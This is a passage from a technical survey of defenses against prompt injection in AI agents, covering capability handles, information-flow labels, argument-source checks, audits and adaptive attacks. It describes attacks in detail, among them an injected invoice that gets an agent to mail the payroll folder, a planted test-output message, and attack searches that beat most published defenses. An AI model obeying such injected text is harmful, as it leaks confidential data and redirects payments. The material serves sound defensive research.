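The perfect scores are expected from this design, since the agent's model never receives the secrets as readable text. The experiment is weaker evidence about injected text, which even without the wrapper never succeeded against Sonnet and succeeded in only 3 of 120 trials against MiniMax. The other leaks came from users' own requests. Sonnet's lower completion rate without the wrapper may be an artifact of the setup, because Sonnet often ran out of turns or time and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an attack.

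Writing typed programs changed the agents' success rates only slightly. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, three models completed 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points more tasks with Scala than with ordinary tool calls. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software problems, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7 percent with Scala and 43.3 percent without it. At most 8 percent of the programs on τ²-bench needed another attempt, and the compiler usually took less than a second.

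On AgentDojo, TACIT allowed one attack in 963 runs with o4-mini-high and none with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In that one run, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted reviews containing the attacker's recommendation, which the benchmark counted as a successful attack. Odersky and colleagues call TACIT's task completion comparable to CaMeL's, but with o4-mini-high it was 29 points lower in the workspace domain and 21 lower in Slack.

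An agent using TACIT can read a result, think and write another program instead of following a fixed plan. Injected text can influence that program, but the compiler limits the damage to what the agent's capabilities allow. Odersky and colleagues argue that TACIT suits long conversations better than CaMeL, because CaMeL's tags disappear once a value enters a model's context as ordinary text, while TACIT's wrapped values stay wrapped from one turn to the next.

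The guarantee has gaps. A program could reveal a secret one bit at a time by running longer for some values than for others. If the host lets the program start external commands, the compiler can't check what those commands do. Proofs exist for the basic type system, but not yet for the safe mode as a whole.

### Cloudflare's Code Mode

Cloudflare offers developers a related design called Code Mode, though its *Codemode* documentation has labeled it a beta. Varda and Pai introduced it in *Code Mode* mainly because models write ordinary code better than they write tool calls. Their training data contains a great deal of real code but few tool calls, most of them artificial.

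The model writes JavaScript, which Cloudflare runs in a sandbox. According to Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works*, each connected service appears there as a global variable, such as `github`. The code receives neither the service's credentials nor the client object that uses them, and by default it can't open its own network connections. Varda and Pai describe such variables as "live objects" rather than strings. Every call on these objects goes to a supervisor outside the sandbox, which adds the access token.

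A developer can require approval for particular functions. When the program reaches a call to one, the run stops and the application can show the user the function and its arguments. After approval, the runtime reruns the program from the beginning and supplies the recorded results of earlier calls. If any call now differs in its function or arguments, the run ends with an error, so the program can't change the recipient after the user has approved a message.

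Code Mode's references can be much broader than those in the invoice program. If the office connected its file server as `files`, with a function `files.read(path)`, the program could open any path that the connector's credentials allow. The variable would protect the password, but the program could still read the payroll folder. To prevent this, the developer would have to write a connector that covers only the invoice folder.

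The documentation describes approval, logging, replay and rollback, but no tracking of where values came from. The model also receives each program's result before it writes the next program, so an invoice returned by the first can influence the second.

### Tasks that depend on what a document says

A planning model that sees only the request can plan only if the request determines what to do. Ma and colleagues sort tasks by how much they depend on outside content. Some requests specify the action and every detail, such as a change of address. Others specify the action but depend on a document for details, such as "pay this bill". The most open requests depend on a document for the action itself, such as "do everything on my to-do list" with a link to the list.

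CaMeL can plan the clerk's invoice task because only the amount and date are missing. For the to-do list, the planning model can write little more than a line that reads the list. To continue, the host would have to let a model read the items and write a second program, and an attacker who can edit the list could influence that program. With no defense on GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded in 87.5 percent of cases when the request left the action open, as the to-do request does, compared with 63.9 and 43.3 percent for the other two kinds of task.

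A program can handle some uncertainty with branches. For example, it could ask the supplier for more time if the invoice is already overdue. Injected text that changes the due date can then change which branch runs, but only among the branches the planning model wrote.

A fixed plan also doesn't stop a leak through an action the plan already includes. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* puts EchoLeak in this category, because the assistant was going to show a reply anyway and the stolen data left in that reply. To stop this, the interpreter needs tags that let it refuse to send text derived from secret data.

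### The cost of policies

Willison quotes the CaMeL paper's concession that users must specify the security policies the interpreter checks and keep them up to date. If the policies are too strict, the interpreter asks for approval so often that the clerk may start clicking "yes" without reading.

Developers may therefore want to let a program declare some untrusted data safe, a step called endorsement. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) analyzes this mathematically. If a plan never endorses anything, it can't violate the policy even when an attacker controls the model that wrote it, as long as the trusted tools label their data correctly and check every sensitive action. Both attacks that succeeded in the paper's tests relied on a plan that endorsed untrusted data. The planning model writes any endorsements into the plan before it sees the data, so text injected into that data can't add one, but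 the model can still endorse data that isn't safe. The host can limit which endorsements it accepts.

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) did not test CaMeL on the paper's own benchmark because running it on so many tasks would have been too expensive.

### Valid references in the wrong combination

None of these systems guarantees that the program does what the user wanted. Suppose the model writes the payslip program with two separate lists:

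```
for file, address in zip(salary_files, addresses):
    mail.send(to=address, body=make_payslip(file))
```

`zip` pairs files with addresses by their position in each list. If the files are in order of staff number and the addresses in order of surname, most employees receive someone else's payslip. The program holds every reference legitimately and all the values come from the company's own records, so neither a type check nor a rule that recipients must come from a trusted source would stop any of the messages. This mistake affects nearly all the payslips, whereas a single mistake in a handle would have affected only one.

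CaMeL's tags can record who may read a value, so they could catch the error. If the host tags each salary file with the employee it belongs to, the interpreter can refuse to mail the payslip to anyone else. But the office has to think of that rule before it sends the first payslip.

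## Preventing injected text from choosing among the agent's own handles

An attacker can deliberately get the model to combine valid references in the wrong way. On payslip day, the injected paragraph can lead the model to read the salaries with handle 3 (the payroll folder) and mail them with handle 2 (the mail sender). The host carries out both calls because both handles are in the agent's own table.

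Hardy's compiler failed in the same way. Capabilities would have protected it because the company's file and the user's file would have arrived separately, each for one purpose. In an agent, text from the clerk and the attacker enters the same context, and the model chooses handles for both from the same table. The attacker only has to describe a resource for the model to supply the capability. When the model writes handle 3, the call looks the same whether the clerk's request or the invoice prompted it.

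### New random labels in each session

Drawing new random handles for every session is an easy partial remedy. If the payroll folder is always handle 3, an attacker can write "open folder 3" in an invoice weeks in advance. With a random handle such as `file-q8zr4m` that changes every session, the attacker can't know which handle to write, and a tool call copied from an old transcript fails.

An attacker doesn't need to know a handle's label, because the context has to describe each handle for the model to find the right folder for a clerk. An injected request for "the salary list" is enough for the model to match the words to the description and copy the label beside it.

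That conclusion comes from reasoning about how agents use handles, and the nearest experiment didn't test labels that change between sessions. In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026), models had to choose between an authorized action and an unauthorized one, each with an opaque identifier. Open-weight models proposed the unauthorized action in 196 of 300 cases, and in 67 of 300 when the prompt explained the policy. These results show that opaque identifiers alone don't keep a model from making the attacker's choice.

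### Giving the agent that reads the invoice fewer handles

If the agent that reads the invoice has no handle for the payroll folder, the injected paragraph can't make the agent open it. Bouras and colleagues apply this idea to coding agents in CapScope, which gives each sub-agent its own permissions. They say CapScope is not an object-capability system. The model still names files and commands with ordinary strings, and the host checks each one against the permissions it stores for that agent.

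A permission pairs a kind of effect (read, write or execute) with a test on the arguments, such as whether a path lies under `src/`. CapScope has a rule for creating permissions, one for passing them on and one for using them:

1. To mint permissions, a model reads the user's request and the names of the project's files, but none of their contents. It proposes what the whole task will need. Ordinary code validates the proposal and freezes it as a ceiling.
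2. To derive permissions for a sub-agent, the host takes the ones that the delegating agent requested, adds any that the sub-agent's role requires, and drops whatever exceeds the ceiling.
3. To invoke a tool, an agent must already hold a permission that covers both the effect and the arguments. Otherwise the host refuses the call.

Injected text can't raise the ceiling because the host fixes it before any agent reads the project. A user could approve an extra permission later, but that option was off in the experiment.

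Bouras and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a repair in which one sub-agent runs the tests and another edits the source code. An attacker has planted a message in the test output saying that a signing key has changed and that the agent should write the new value to `src/auth/keys.py`. The repair requires writing to source files, so a single policy for the whole task would allow this write too. Under CapScope, the sub-agent that reads the test output can run tests but can't write anything.

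CapScope was the fourth setup in the coding-agent experiment described earlier. The full results separate the other three setups and show what the protection cost:

| Permissions | Attacker's action carried out | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent has all the user's rights | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| One fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
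| One policy written for the task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope, with separate permissions for each agent | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The last two rows are the most informative comparison, because in both setups the host fixed the policy before any agent read injected text. Under CapScope, the model still proposed the attacker's action in 34 of the 75 runs, but the host blocked it in most of those 34.

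All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md, an instruction file that the toolkit loads automatically and the coordinating agent normally reads. Bouras and colleagues trace them to two faults in how the system granted permissions. Some grants were wider than the subtask needed, such as a whole directory instead of one file. In other cases, the injected text influenced the description of the subtask, so the sub-agent received the permission the attacker wanted. Neither fault can grant permissions beyond the ceiling, but it is still risky to let an agent that grants permissions read untrusted text.

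Much of the extra time came from repeated attempts, which occurred in 27 of the 34 runs where the model proposed the attacker's action. Five runs reached the 900-second limit, which pulled the mean well above the median of 208 seconds. Of the seven failed repairs, two failed because the ceiling left out a write permission that the repair needed. In two others, the sub-agent without write access found the correct edit, but the edit never reached the sub-agent that could make it. The remaining three had passing tests but ran out of time.

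All the runs used one model, qwen3.5-flash, which is another reason not to rely on the exact rates. CapScope also doesn't protect secrets, because its command tool allows search programs such as `grep`, which can read files outside an agent's read permission. An office that used it would have to isolate the payroll folder separately.

The office could have one sub-agent read invoices, with only the invoice folder in its table, and another prepare payslips. The remaining route for an attack is then the first sub-agent's answer, because free text can carry the injected paragraph to an agent that holds the payroll folder. The host can close most of that route by accepting only an amount and a date as the answer.

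### Restricting an agent after it reads untrusted text

When a task requires the same agent to read an untrusted document and hold a sensitive handle, the host can record what the model has read and restrict its later calls accordingly. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe one such system, Microsoft's FIDES, in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*.

FIDES attaches two labels to every piece of data. One records whether an attacker could have influenced the data, and the other lists who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any part is, and only people allowed to read every part may read it. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

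The host checks these labels before each call. An action with consequences must come from a trusted context, and data may go only to people on its list of readers. If only the clerk and the finance manager may read the salary list, mailing it to the attacker breaks the second rule, even when the model is following instructions injected through the invoice. The second rule alone wouldn't stop injected text from triggering a payment, so FIDES also needs the first.

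Taken literally, the first rule would stop an agent from doing anything important after reading an invoice. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted results in variables. The model sees a name such as `#read_emails_0` instead of the text, and can pass that name to another tool. The variable is a handle for a value. The context stays trusted because the text never enters it.

If the next step depends on the hidden text, FIDES can use a second model, which has no tools, to read it, as CaMeL does. For example, the agent may need to know whether an email asks for a meeting. A yes-or-no answer gives the attacker one bit of influence over the plan, so a policy can allow it where it would refuse free text. The second model can then extract the meeting details into another variable, which the agent passes to the calendar without reading it.

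On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, injected text succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES with its policies switched off, and never against FIDES with them on. These counts exclude cases that the benchmark scored as successful attacks but that Costa and colleagues, after checking by hand, considered harmless or wrongly scored.

The next table gives the share of tasks completed when there is no attack. In the middle column, the host enforces the policies on an agent that can't hide text in variables.

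| AgentDojo domain | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Variables let the agent complete some of the tasks it would otherwise fail because of the policies, except in travel, where the policies rarely block anything and GPT-4o had trouble using variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks.

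The perfect security score depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, but an office doesn't know in advance where attackers will write. The result therefore shows that FIDES reliably enforces correct labels, not that an office would label its fields correctly. FIDES also has a smaller leak, since someone who can observe which tools the agent calls may infer something about the data it read.

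### Checking where each argument came from

A single email can legitimately mix trusted and untrusted parts. The clerk names the recipient, while the invoice supplies the amount and due date in the email's body. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* that injected text becomes dangerous when it determines an argument that directs the agent's authority, such as a recipient, a file path or a command.

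Their system, PACT, gives every argument a role. A recipient is a "target" and a message body is "content", and there are further roles for commands, credentials, selectors and settings. PACT ranks sources from trusted constants down through the user and tool outputs to external content. A value that combines several sources keeps all of them on record and gets the trust level of the lowest. In simplified form, the check before each call is:

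```
def check(tool, arguments):
    for name, value in arguments.items():
        role = contracts[tool][name]        # "target", "content", ...
        trust = min(level[s] for s in value.sources)
        if trust < required[role]:
            return error(name + ": source not allowed here")
    return run(tool, arguments)
```

In the office, `to` would require a value from the clerk or a trusted constant, and `body` would accept anything. The finance manager's address would pass and the attacker's would fail, while the amount from the invoice would be allowed in the body.

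Fan and colleagues prove that a check with one verdict for the whole call can't stop injected text from choosing among the agent's handles without also blocking legitimate calls. Suppose two emails both have bodies taken from an outside document, but the user chose the recipient of the first and the document chose the recipient of the second. A check that tests only whether the call contains untrusted data must treat them alike, so it either blocks the legitimate email or allows the attack.

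They count FIDES among the systems with this weakness. But Costa and colleagues describe a policy that requires a trusted recipient and allows an untrusted message, so the contrast is smaller than it appears.

PACT handled all 17 test scenarios correctly when the researchers supplied the correct source of every value. In a test comparing roles with coarser rules, the agent completed 8.3 percent of legitimate tasks when PACT treated each call as a single unit, 58.3 percent when it assigned one trust level to all of a call's arguments, and 100 percent when it used roles.

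The record of sources must also carry over from one step to the next. Otherwise an attacker could have the agent save an address in a note and read it back, so that the address would seem to come from the office's own notes. When the researchers removed this tracking between steps, security fell from 100 to 80 percent.

For the full AgentDojo test, software had to infer the roles and sources. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks completed, and how many of 27 attacks succeeded against the undefended agent. The attack counts are converted from the published percentages.

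| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no defense | Tasks, no defense | Tasks, CaMeL | Tasks, PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-turbo | 2 of 27 | 20.6% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Qwen-plus | 3 of 27 | 60.8% | 29.9% | 45.4% |
| Qwen-max | 1 of 27 | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1 of 27 | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3 of 27 | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% |

With PACT, no attack succeeded on the last three models. For the first two, the paper's table gives 100 percent security but its text gives 96.3 percent, which would mean one successful attack. The security figures are weak evidence because so few attacks worked even without a defense. Ma and Schmid measured a 31 percent success rate on GPT-4o-mini, compared with the paper's 11 percent. Task completion is a more useful comparison, and PACT completed more tasks than CaMeL on every model.

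Inferring roles and sources is the weak point. On 20 real MCP tools, the software assigned 87.1 percent of roles and 77.4 percent of sources correctly. It derives the roles partly from the tools' descriptions, which the server's operator writes, so a malicious operator could describe a forwarding address as message text. *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) makes a similar point about a defense that hides dangerous tools from the model: an attacker who can corrupt the declarations the defense reads can undermine it. For tools as sensitive as payroll and mail, a person at the office should write the roles.

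### When the argument is a handle

Fan and colleagues exclude attacks in which the model calls a dangerous tool with trusted constants. That exclusion matters here because handles are trusted constants. When the injected paragraph in the invoice leads the model to write 3, the character comes from the host's list, so a check that traces only where characters came from will approve it, even though the injected text prompted the choice.

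PACT would still block an email to an address that appears only in the invoice. But suppose the clerk asked the agent to reply to the supplier, and the attacker has taken over the supplier's mailbox. The injected paragraph contains an instruction to include the salary list in that reply. PACT would allow the email because the recipient comes from the clerk, the handle comes from the host, and the body may contain anything. FIDES's list of readers would stop it.

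*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* describes a system, CXI, that tracks both where a value's text came from and what influenced the model to choose it. CXI treats a tool name copied from a trusted registry as untrusted if untrusted text led the model to choose it. The same rule can apply to a handle.

A host can't observe why a model made a choice. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) tests from the outside whether the authority of a statement's source affects the model's choice, by changing only that authority and keeping the statement and the task the same. This can reveal patterns in a model's behavior, but it can't show that an individual call was free of injected influence.

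CXI therefore controls which text the model can use when it fills in each sensitive field. In the office, one model call could read the invoice, and a second call, given only the clerk's request and the list of handles, could choose which file to open. The injected paragraph can't influence the second call because it isn't in that call's input. If the office runs an open-weight model itself, the software can also block the model's attention to untrusted text while the model writes a sensitive field. With a hosted model, the office can control only what it sends.

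Actions still need facts from the document, and CXI provides two ways to pass them. In a typed release, ordinary code validates a value and allows it in one specific field. For example, a file path from an error log can fill `file_path`, but the log's text can't determine which tool is used or mark a change as approved. An opaque data slot carries text that the receiving tool treats as plain data, such as a log line quoted in a comment. If another agent reads the comment later, the text counts as untrusted again.

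CXI also authorizes the call itself, separately from its arguments. The host issues a single-use permission for one specific action, which is consumed when the action runs. If injected text then prompts the agent to "retry" a payment, the new call has no permission, even if every argument is correct.

In 400 runs with coding agents, CXI carried out no action that lacked authorization, and the agents completed 231 tasks safely. Of the other 169 runs, the host couldn't parse the model's output in 73, had no authorization for the proposed change in 61, and carried out an authorized action that didn't solve the task in 35. The AgentDojo test had 199 safe completions in 720 runs, but those runs cover six defense setups, so the totals don't give a completion rate for CXI.

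A smaller test compared CXI with an approximation of role-based source checking. The approximation rejected 12 of 20 attacks, and CXI rejected all 20. Both allowed six legitimate actions. The researchers chose the cases to show what gets through when each check is missing, so the result doesn't predict how often such attacks would occur.

The rules take work to write. A review of the policies for 24 types of action covered 149 fields and initially found 18 problems, nine of them severe. They included overly broad data slots and approvals that the system accepted in ordinary prose.

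### Frameworks that check only the tool and the argument types

Many agents run without any of these checks. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of three popular developer kits: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit for payments. All three limit which tools a model can call, which the paper calls capability gating, but by default none checks whether the agent may use the particular values the model writes.

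By default, LangChain looks up the tool by name, usually checks that the arguments have the right types, and runs it. Developers can add human approval. Stripe's kit also restricts the available actions and the permissions of its access key, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount or customer the model supplies.

To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed tool call that changed a merchant's payout account to `acct_ATTACKER_999`. LangChain made the change in a simulated payment system. ScopeGate, a program that checks tool calls, then blocked the same call because the account wasn't on a list of verified accounts. ScopeGate also sets a maximum amount, requires a unique key where a repeated call could do harm, and blocks any tool that isn't in its policy.

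ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it. In a further test, another model received the reason for each refusal and tried again, for 40 rounds. All 29 of its unauthorized attempts failed. An early version of ScopeGate accepted NaN ("not a number") as an amount, because any check of whether NaN exceeds a limit returns false. Auditors should test any spending limit with this value.

The author wrote both the program and its tests, and didn't examine Stripe's remote server. The finding about defaults is easier to rely on because anyone can check it in the public code.

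Models often propose the calls that such a check would need to catch. Mellafe Zuvic also reports a test of 27 models in which the injected text presented the attacker's action as part of the user's task. On average, the 12 cheaper models attempted the action in 60 percent of trials and the 15 flagship models in 19 percent, though rates varied widely within both groups.

The systems differ on who may write the policy. Mellafe Zuvic insists that no part of it should come from a language model, even in advance. CapScope lets a model propose the ceiling if the model has seen only trusted input. A hand-written list is safer against a misled model but works only when the office knows the permitted values beforehand. Even then, injected text can make the agent choose the wrong value from the list and send one supplier's payment to another.

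### When the document has to choose the recipient

All of these checks have the same trade-off as CaMeL when the clerk wants a payment confirmation sent to the contact named in the invoice. A rule that accepts only recipients supplied by the clerk blocks the task, but an exception for the invoice lets an attacker who changes its contact line receive the confirmation.

A more precise check on sources can't distinguish the genuine address from the altered one, because both come from the same document, fill the same argument, have the same type and answer the same request. A check that receives identical information about both addresses must accept both or reject both, so Fan and colleagues' argument against checking whole calls applies to their own system here. Some of SecureClaw's remaining failures also involved recipients the attacker had chosen.

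Tasks that depend on outside content are common, at least in benchmarks. Costa and colleagues found that the right sequence of actions depended on what the agent read in 43.8 percent of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 42.9 percent of its Slack tasks. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to follow the instructions in a file. FIDES blocks most of these tasks by design.

The office can narrow the problem by comparing the address with its own supplier records. A typed release in CXI can include such a lookup, and PACT has a similar provision for approved procedures. The invoice can then affect only which of the office's known contacts is used. A new supplier has no record, however, and asking the clerk to approve the address doesn't help if the clerk can only check it against the invoice. Somebody has to confirm it another way, for example by calling a number that didn't come from the invoice.

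*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that defenses which try to separate data from instructions miss attacks that manipulate the context, and also interfere when following outside content is appropriate. The altered invoice shows why the two are hard to separate. Its contact line contains no instruction, only a false address where the clerk told the agent to look.

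## Testing whether the scheme holds

A handle table should make some calls impossible, whatever the model writes. An auditor can test whether the host enforces this by replacing the model with a program that emits arbitrary tool calls. Injected text can still get the model to misuse the handles it does hold, so the auditor also gives the real model documents with injected text and counts how often the attacker's action happens.

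### Why a well-behaved model proves nothing about the host

Suppose the office runs its invoice agent on 500 invoices containing injected text, and the model never requests the payroll folder. The host never had to refuse anything, so a host that opened every path it received would have produced the same result. The result also no longer applies once the office changes models.

A run tests the host only if the model proposes the attacker's action. The model did so in 34 of CapScope's 75 runs, so the other 41 don't show whether the host would have blocked the action. Bouras and colleagues therefore recorded proposals separately from effects. To count effects, they designed each malicious action to leave a unique marker on the disk and checked for the marker after the run, without relying on the model's account or the host's log.

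Ma and Schmid also kept the two questions apart by sending manipulated requests straight to SecureClaw's executor, in addition to running the benchmarks.

### Replacing the model with a program

The auditor sets up an isolated copy of the host with invented salaries and a mail server that stores messages instead of sending them. A program then supplies the tool calls:

```
allowed = {("invoices", "list"), ("invoices", "read"),
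           ("mail", "send")}               # written by the auditor

def test_host(host, calls):
    for call in calls:                     # prepared calls, then random ones
        host.handle("invoice-agent", call) # as if the model had written it
    for effect in server_logs():           # kept by the file and mail servers
        assert (effect.resource, effect.operation) in allowed
```

The auditor has to write `allowed` by hand, because a test that copied it from the host's table would miss any mistake in the table. The program should have everything an attacker might learn, including real file paths, other agents' handles and the host's source code. Some of the random calls should have missing fields, wrong types or values such as NaN.

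The prepared calls must also include legitimate ones, such as reading the invoice and mailing the finance manager. Otherwise a host that refuses everything would pass.

Ordinary code normally returns the same result for the same call, so one attempt per case is usually enough. The exceptions are tests of expiry times and simultaneous calls, which the auditor should repeat with different timing.

This program tests only calls that go through the host. The auditor also has to look for other routes, such as a shell tool that can open the payroll folder directly. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorization gateway with a command-line check for this problem. The check scans the configuration files of common agent programs and fails if the gateway is registered alongside built-in shell, file or web tools that do the same job. *aiAuthZ* also proposes a network that leaves the agent no route except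 the gateway, which is stronger evidence than a clean scan.

### Five tests

A host can't distinguish a guessed handle from an invented one, so one test covers both failures. Leakage needs two tests. The expected results below are for a host with a handle table.

| What the auditor submits | Failure | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| A handle the host never issued to this agent | Guessing, invention | An error, and no access in the file server's log |
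| A handle from another agent's session | Leakage and replay | An error, or the submitting agent's own resource if its table has the same number |
| A handle in prose, such as a message body | Leakage | The same characters come out, unresolved |
| A live handle with one character changed | Miscopying | An error for every altered handle |
| A document that asks for a resource the agent holds | Misdirection | The host carries out the call unless a rule about sources forbids it |

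The program, acting as the invoice agent, tries three references that agent was never issued: handle 3, `folder-payroll` and the real path of the salary file. Each attempt should return an error, and an empty listing fails the test. Trying random strings is not a useful test of a 128-bit Swiss number, because even a billion guesses would cover a negligible fraction of the possible values. The auditor should instead check the number's length and the generator that produced it.

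**Another session's handle.** The auditor records the payslip agent's handles, ends its run, and submits them from the invoice agent. The auditor should then repeat the test after the host revokes a handle and restores an older saved state. If a server looks up the handles, the auditor also submits them under another employee's account. For a Swiss number, the useful test is to submit it after it expires, when it should fail. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's 593 tests for AgentCap cover issuing, delegation, revocation and other operations.

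**Handle in prose.** The program, acting as the payslip agent, writes `3` and `{{3}}` in the body of an email, and the auditor puts the same text in an invoice. The stored email and the model's context should contain exactly those characters. To find leaks elsewhere, the auditor can put a unique marker in the payroll folder and search for it after each run. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) uses such markers and checks nine output channels, including outbound messages, saved memory, logs, configuration changes and the output of scheduled jobs. Each task has its own marker and runs in a fresh container, so a marker in an unauthorized channel can't be left over from another test. An exact search can still miss an encoded copy.

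One test checks whether a handle with one wrong character can open a file. A six-character handle made of lower-case letters and digits has 6 × 35 = 210 variants with one character changed. The program can try them all for 50 salary files in 10,500 calls. None of these calls should open a file if the host makes any two handles differ in at least three characters. Handles that are plain numbers from 1 to 50 will fail this test.

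In the planted-document test, the scripted program reads a document that asks for the salaries, requests the payroll folder as the payslip agent, and emails the contents to an outside address. A host with only a handle table should carry out both calls, which shows the auditor what a misled agent could do. A host that also restricts recipients by source, as PACT does, should refuse the email. The auditor then repeats the test with the real model, varying the document, the task and the position of the injected text, and counts the emails the mail server stored.

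### What zero successes show

Suppose the attacker's action never happens in *n* runs with the real model. If its true rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no successes is (1 − *p*)^*n*. An exact two-sided 95 percent interval leaves 2.5 percent at each end, so its upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability is 0.025:

*p* = 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*) ≈ 3.7/*n*

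The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.025 is about −3.69.

| Runs with no successes | Exact upper bound | 3.7/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 21.8% | 24.7% |
| 75 | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| 2,000 | 0.184% | 0.185% |

An auditor who wants an upper bound below 1 percent needs at least 368 runs without a success. Some researchers instead report a one-sided bound, which is about 3/*n* for *n* such runs, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

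The 2,000-run row matches the interval of 0 to 0.18 percent that Ma and Schmid report for SecureClaw on ASB. CapScope had three successes in 75 runs, and the same method gives an interval of about 0.8 to 11 percent. Bouras and colleagues also report 0 successes in 15 runs for each of four places where they put injected text, but each of these results is compatible with a true rate of more than one in five.

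The runs also have to be independent samples of the attacks the office will face. CapScope's 75 runs used only five different injected texts, one per task, each placed in five locations and run three times in each. Repeating these runs a thousand times would mostly give a more precise rate for those five texts.

### Attackers who adapt

An attacker can try many versions of a text, see which come closest and keep the one that works, rather than picking one at random from the auditor's test set. Even independent attempts raise the overall chance of success. If the true success rate were 0.184 percent, the upper bound after 2,000 clean runs, an attacker who sent 1,000 different invoices would have about an 84 percent chance of at least one success.

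Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve published defenses against attacks designed for each one. The original evaluations of most of these defenses reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the twelve. One search method used a language model to rewrite the injected text repeatedly, based on how well earlier versions had worked.

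On AgentDojo, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against Spotlighting, which uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, while the search succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injected text, the success rate rose from 2 percent with fixed attacks to 96 percent with the search.

Attackers also did better when they knew how a defense worked. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless request to summarize the tool results, and treats a tool call that appears in both runs as a sign of injection. The automated search succeeded 76 percent of the time without knowledge of the defense. When the attacker knew the design, the search found text that behaved differently during the summary run, and the rate rose to 95 percent. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who collectively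 succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69 percent.

The study is strong evidence against relying on a low misdirection rate from a fixed set of documents. For the planted-document test, the auditor should therefore give the testers the full design, let them revise their texts after each result, and report how many attempts they had. The study is no evidence that rewording a document can get past a correct handle table, because all twelve defenses depend on a model's behavior, through prompts, training, detectors or hidden checks.

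Even then, 3.7/*n* doesn't apply to the attempts, because each depends on the earlier ones. Mellafe Zuvic therefore claims only that the adapting model tested didn't bypass ScopeGate in 40 rounds, not that a bypass is impossible.

### What a proof can add

A proof can cover every possible injected text, within a mathematical model of the agent. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, compares the real agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor (the code that allows or denies each call). The only difference is that the reference agent's language model never obeys untrusted content.

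An agent leaks if two runs with the same attacker-written documents but different secrets look different to the attacker. It is still "relatively secure" if the reference agent can also reveal the difference between those secrets, possibly in response to another document. For example, an assistant may be meant to send the user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. Injected text that obtains the calendar then gains nothing that a genuine request wouldn't. If the injected text also obtains a password reset code, the assistant is not relatively secure.

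The auditor can use the same idea as a test. The scripted program processes the same planted invoice twice, with different invented salaries, and the auditor compares the outgoing messages. If the messages differ, the agent has leaked something about the salaries. The auditor then checks whether the task was supposed to reveal it.

In one case, Dongol considers an agent with a capability monitor, which stores the set of tools the agent may use. The agent looks up a private account number, reads an email and summarizes the email. If the agent also has a tool for fetching web pages, text injected through the email can make it fetch an address that contains the number, so Dongol judges the agent not relatively secure. The agent is relatively secure if the monitor revokes the fetch tool when the agent reads the email.

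Dongol generalizes this to any plan. If, at the first untrusted read, the monitor revokes every tool that injected text could call and never grants those tools back, the agent is relatively secure against an attacker who sees the content and order of its messages. The proof assumes that each injection is a single call and that the model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance. Under this rule, the agent handling the clerk's request would lose the mail sender before it could mail the amount. The definition of relative security doesn't count that loss because the reference agent loses the tool too, so an auditor has to test separately whether the agent still completes its tasks.

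Dongol's *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* extends the comparison to actions. An agent has relative integrity if the reference agent, given the same trusted inputs, could produce every sequence of actions that an attacker can cause. Suppose the clerk asks an agent to pay an invoice. Injected text that adds a second payment or deletes an email violates relative integrity, because no invoice would make the reference agent do either. Text that changes the payee doesn't violate it, because an invoice could have named the attacker. Relative integrity therefore wouldn't protect the office from an altered payee or contact line.

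An agent can also pass separate checks on leaks and actions but fail when the two are checked together. In recorded data from a game in which players guard accounts with secret codes, one input got the model to open 43 accounts. Dongol placed an invented private record behind each. The reference agent could release any one record to somebody who supplied its code, so the first two properties hold. But no single input would make it release them all. A stricter property, relative robustness, requires the same reference runs to match both the leak and the actions, and the model-based agent fails it. Comparing the secret codes with an ordinary program instead of the model fixes the problem.

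Dongol checked the proofs with Isabelle, a program that verifies each logical step. This rules out most errors in the reasoning, but it doesn't show that the office's host matches the mathematical model. Dongol lists seven assumptions that the host has to meet:

- A trusted interpreter runs the plan, so the model can't skip or change its steps.
- Every tool call and every read of untrusted text passes through the monitor, which handles requests one by one.
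- Untrusted text enters the context only after the monitor has allowed the read.
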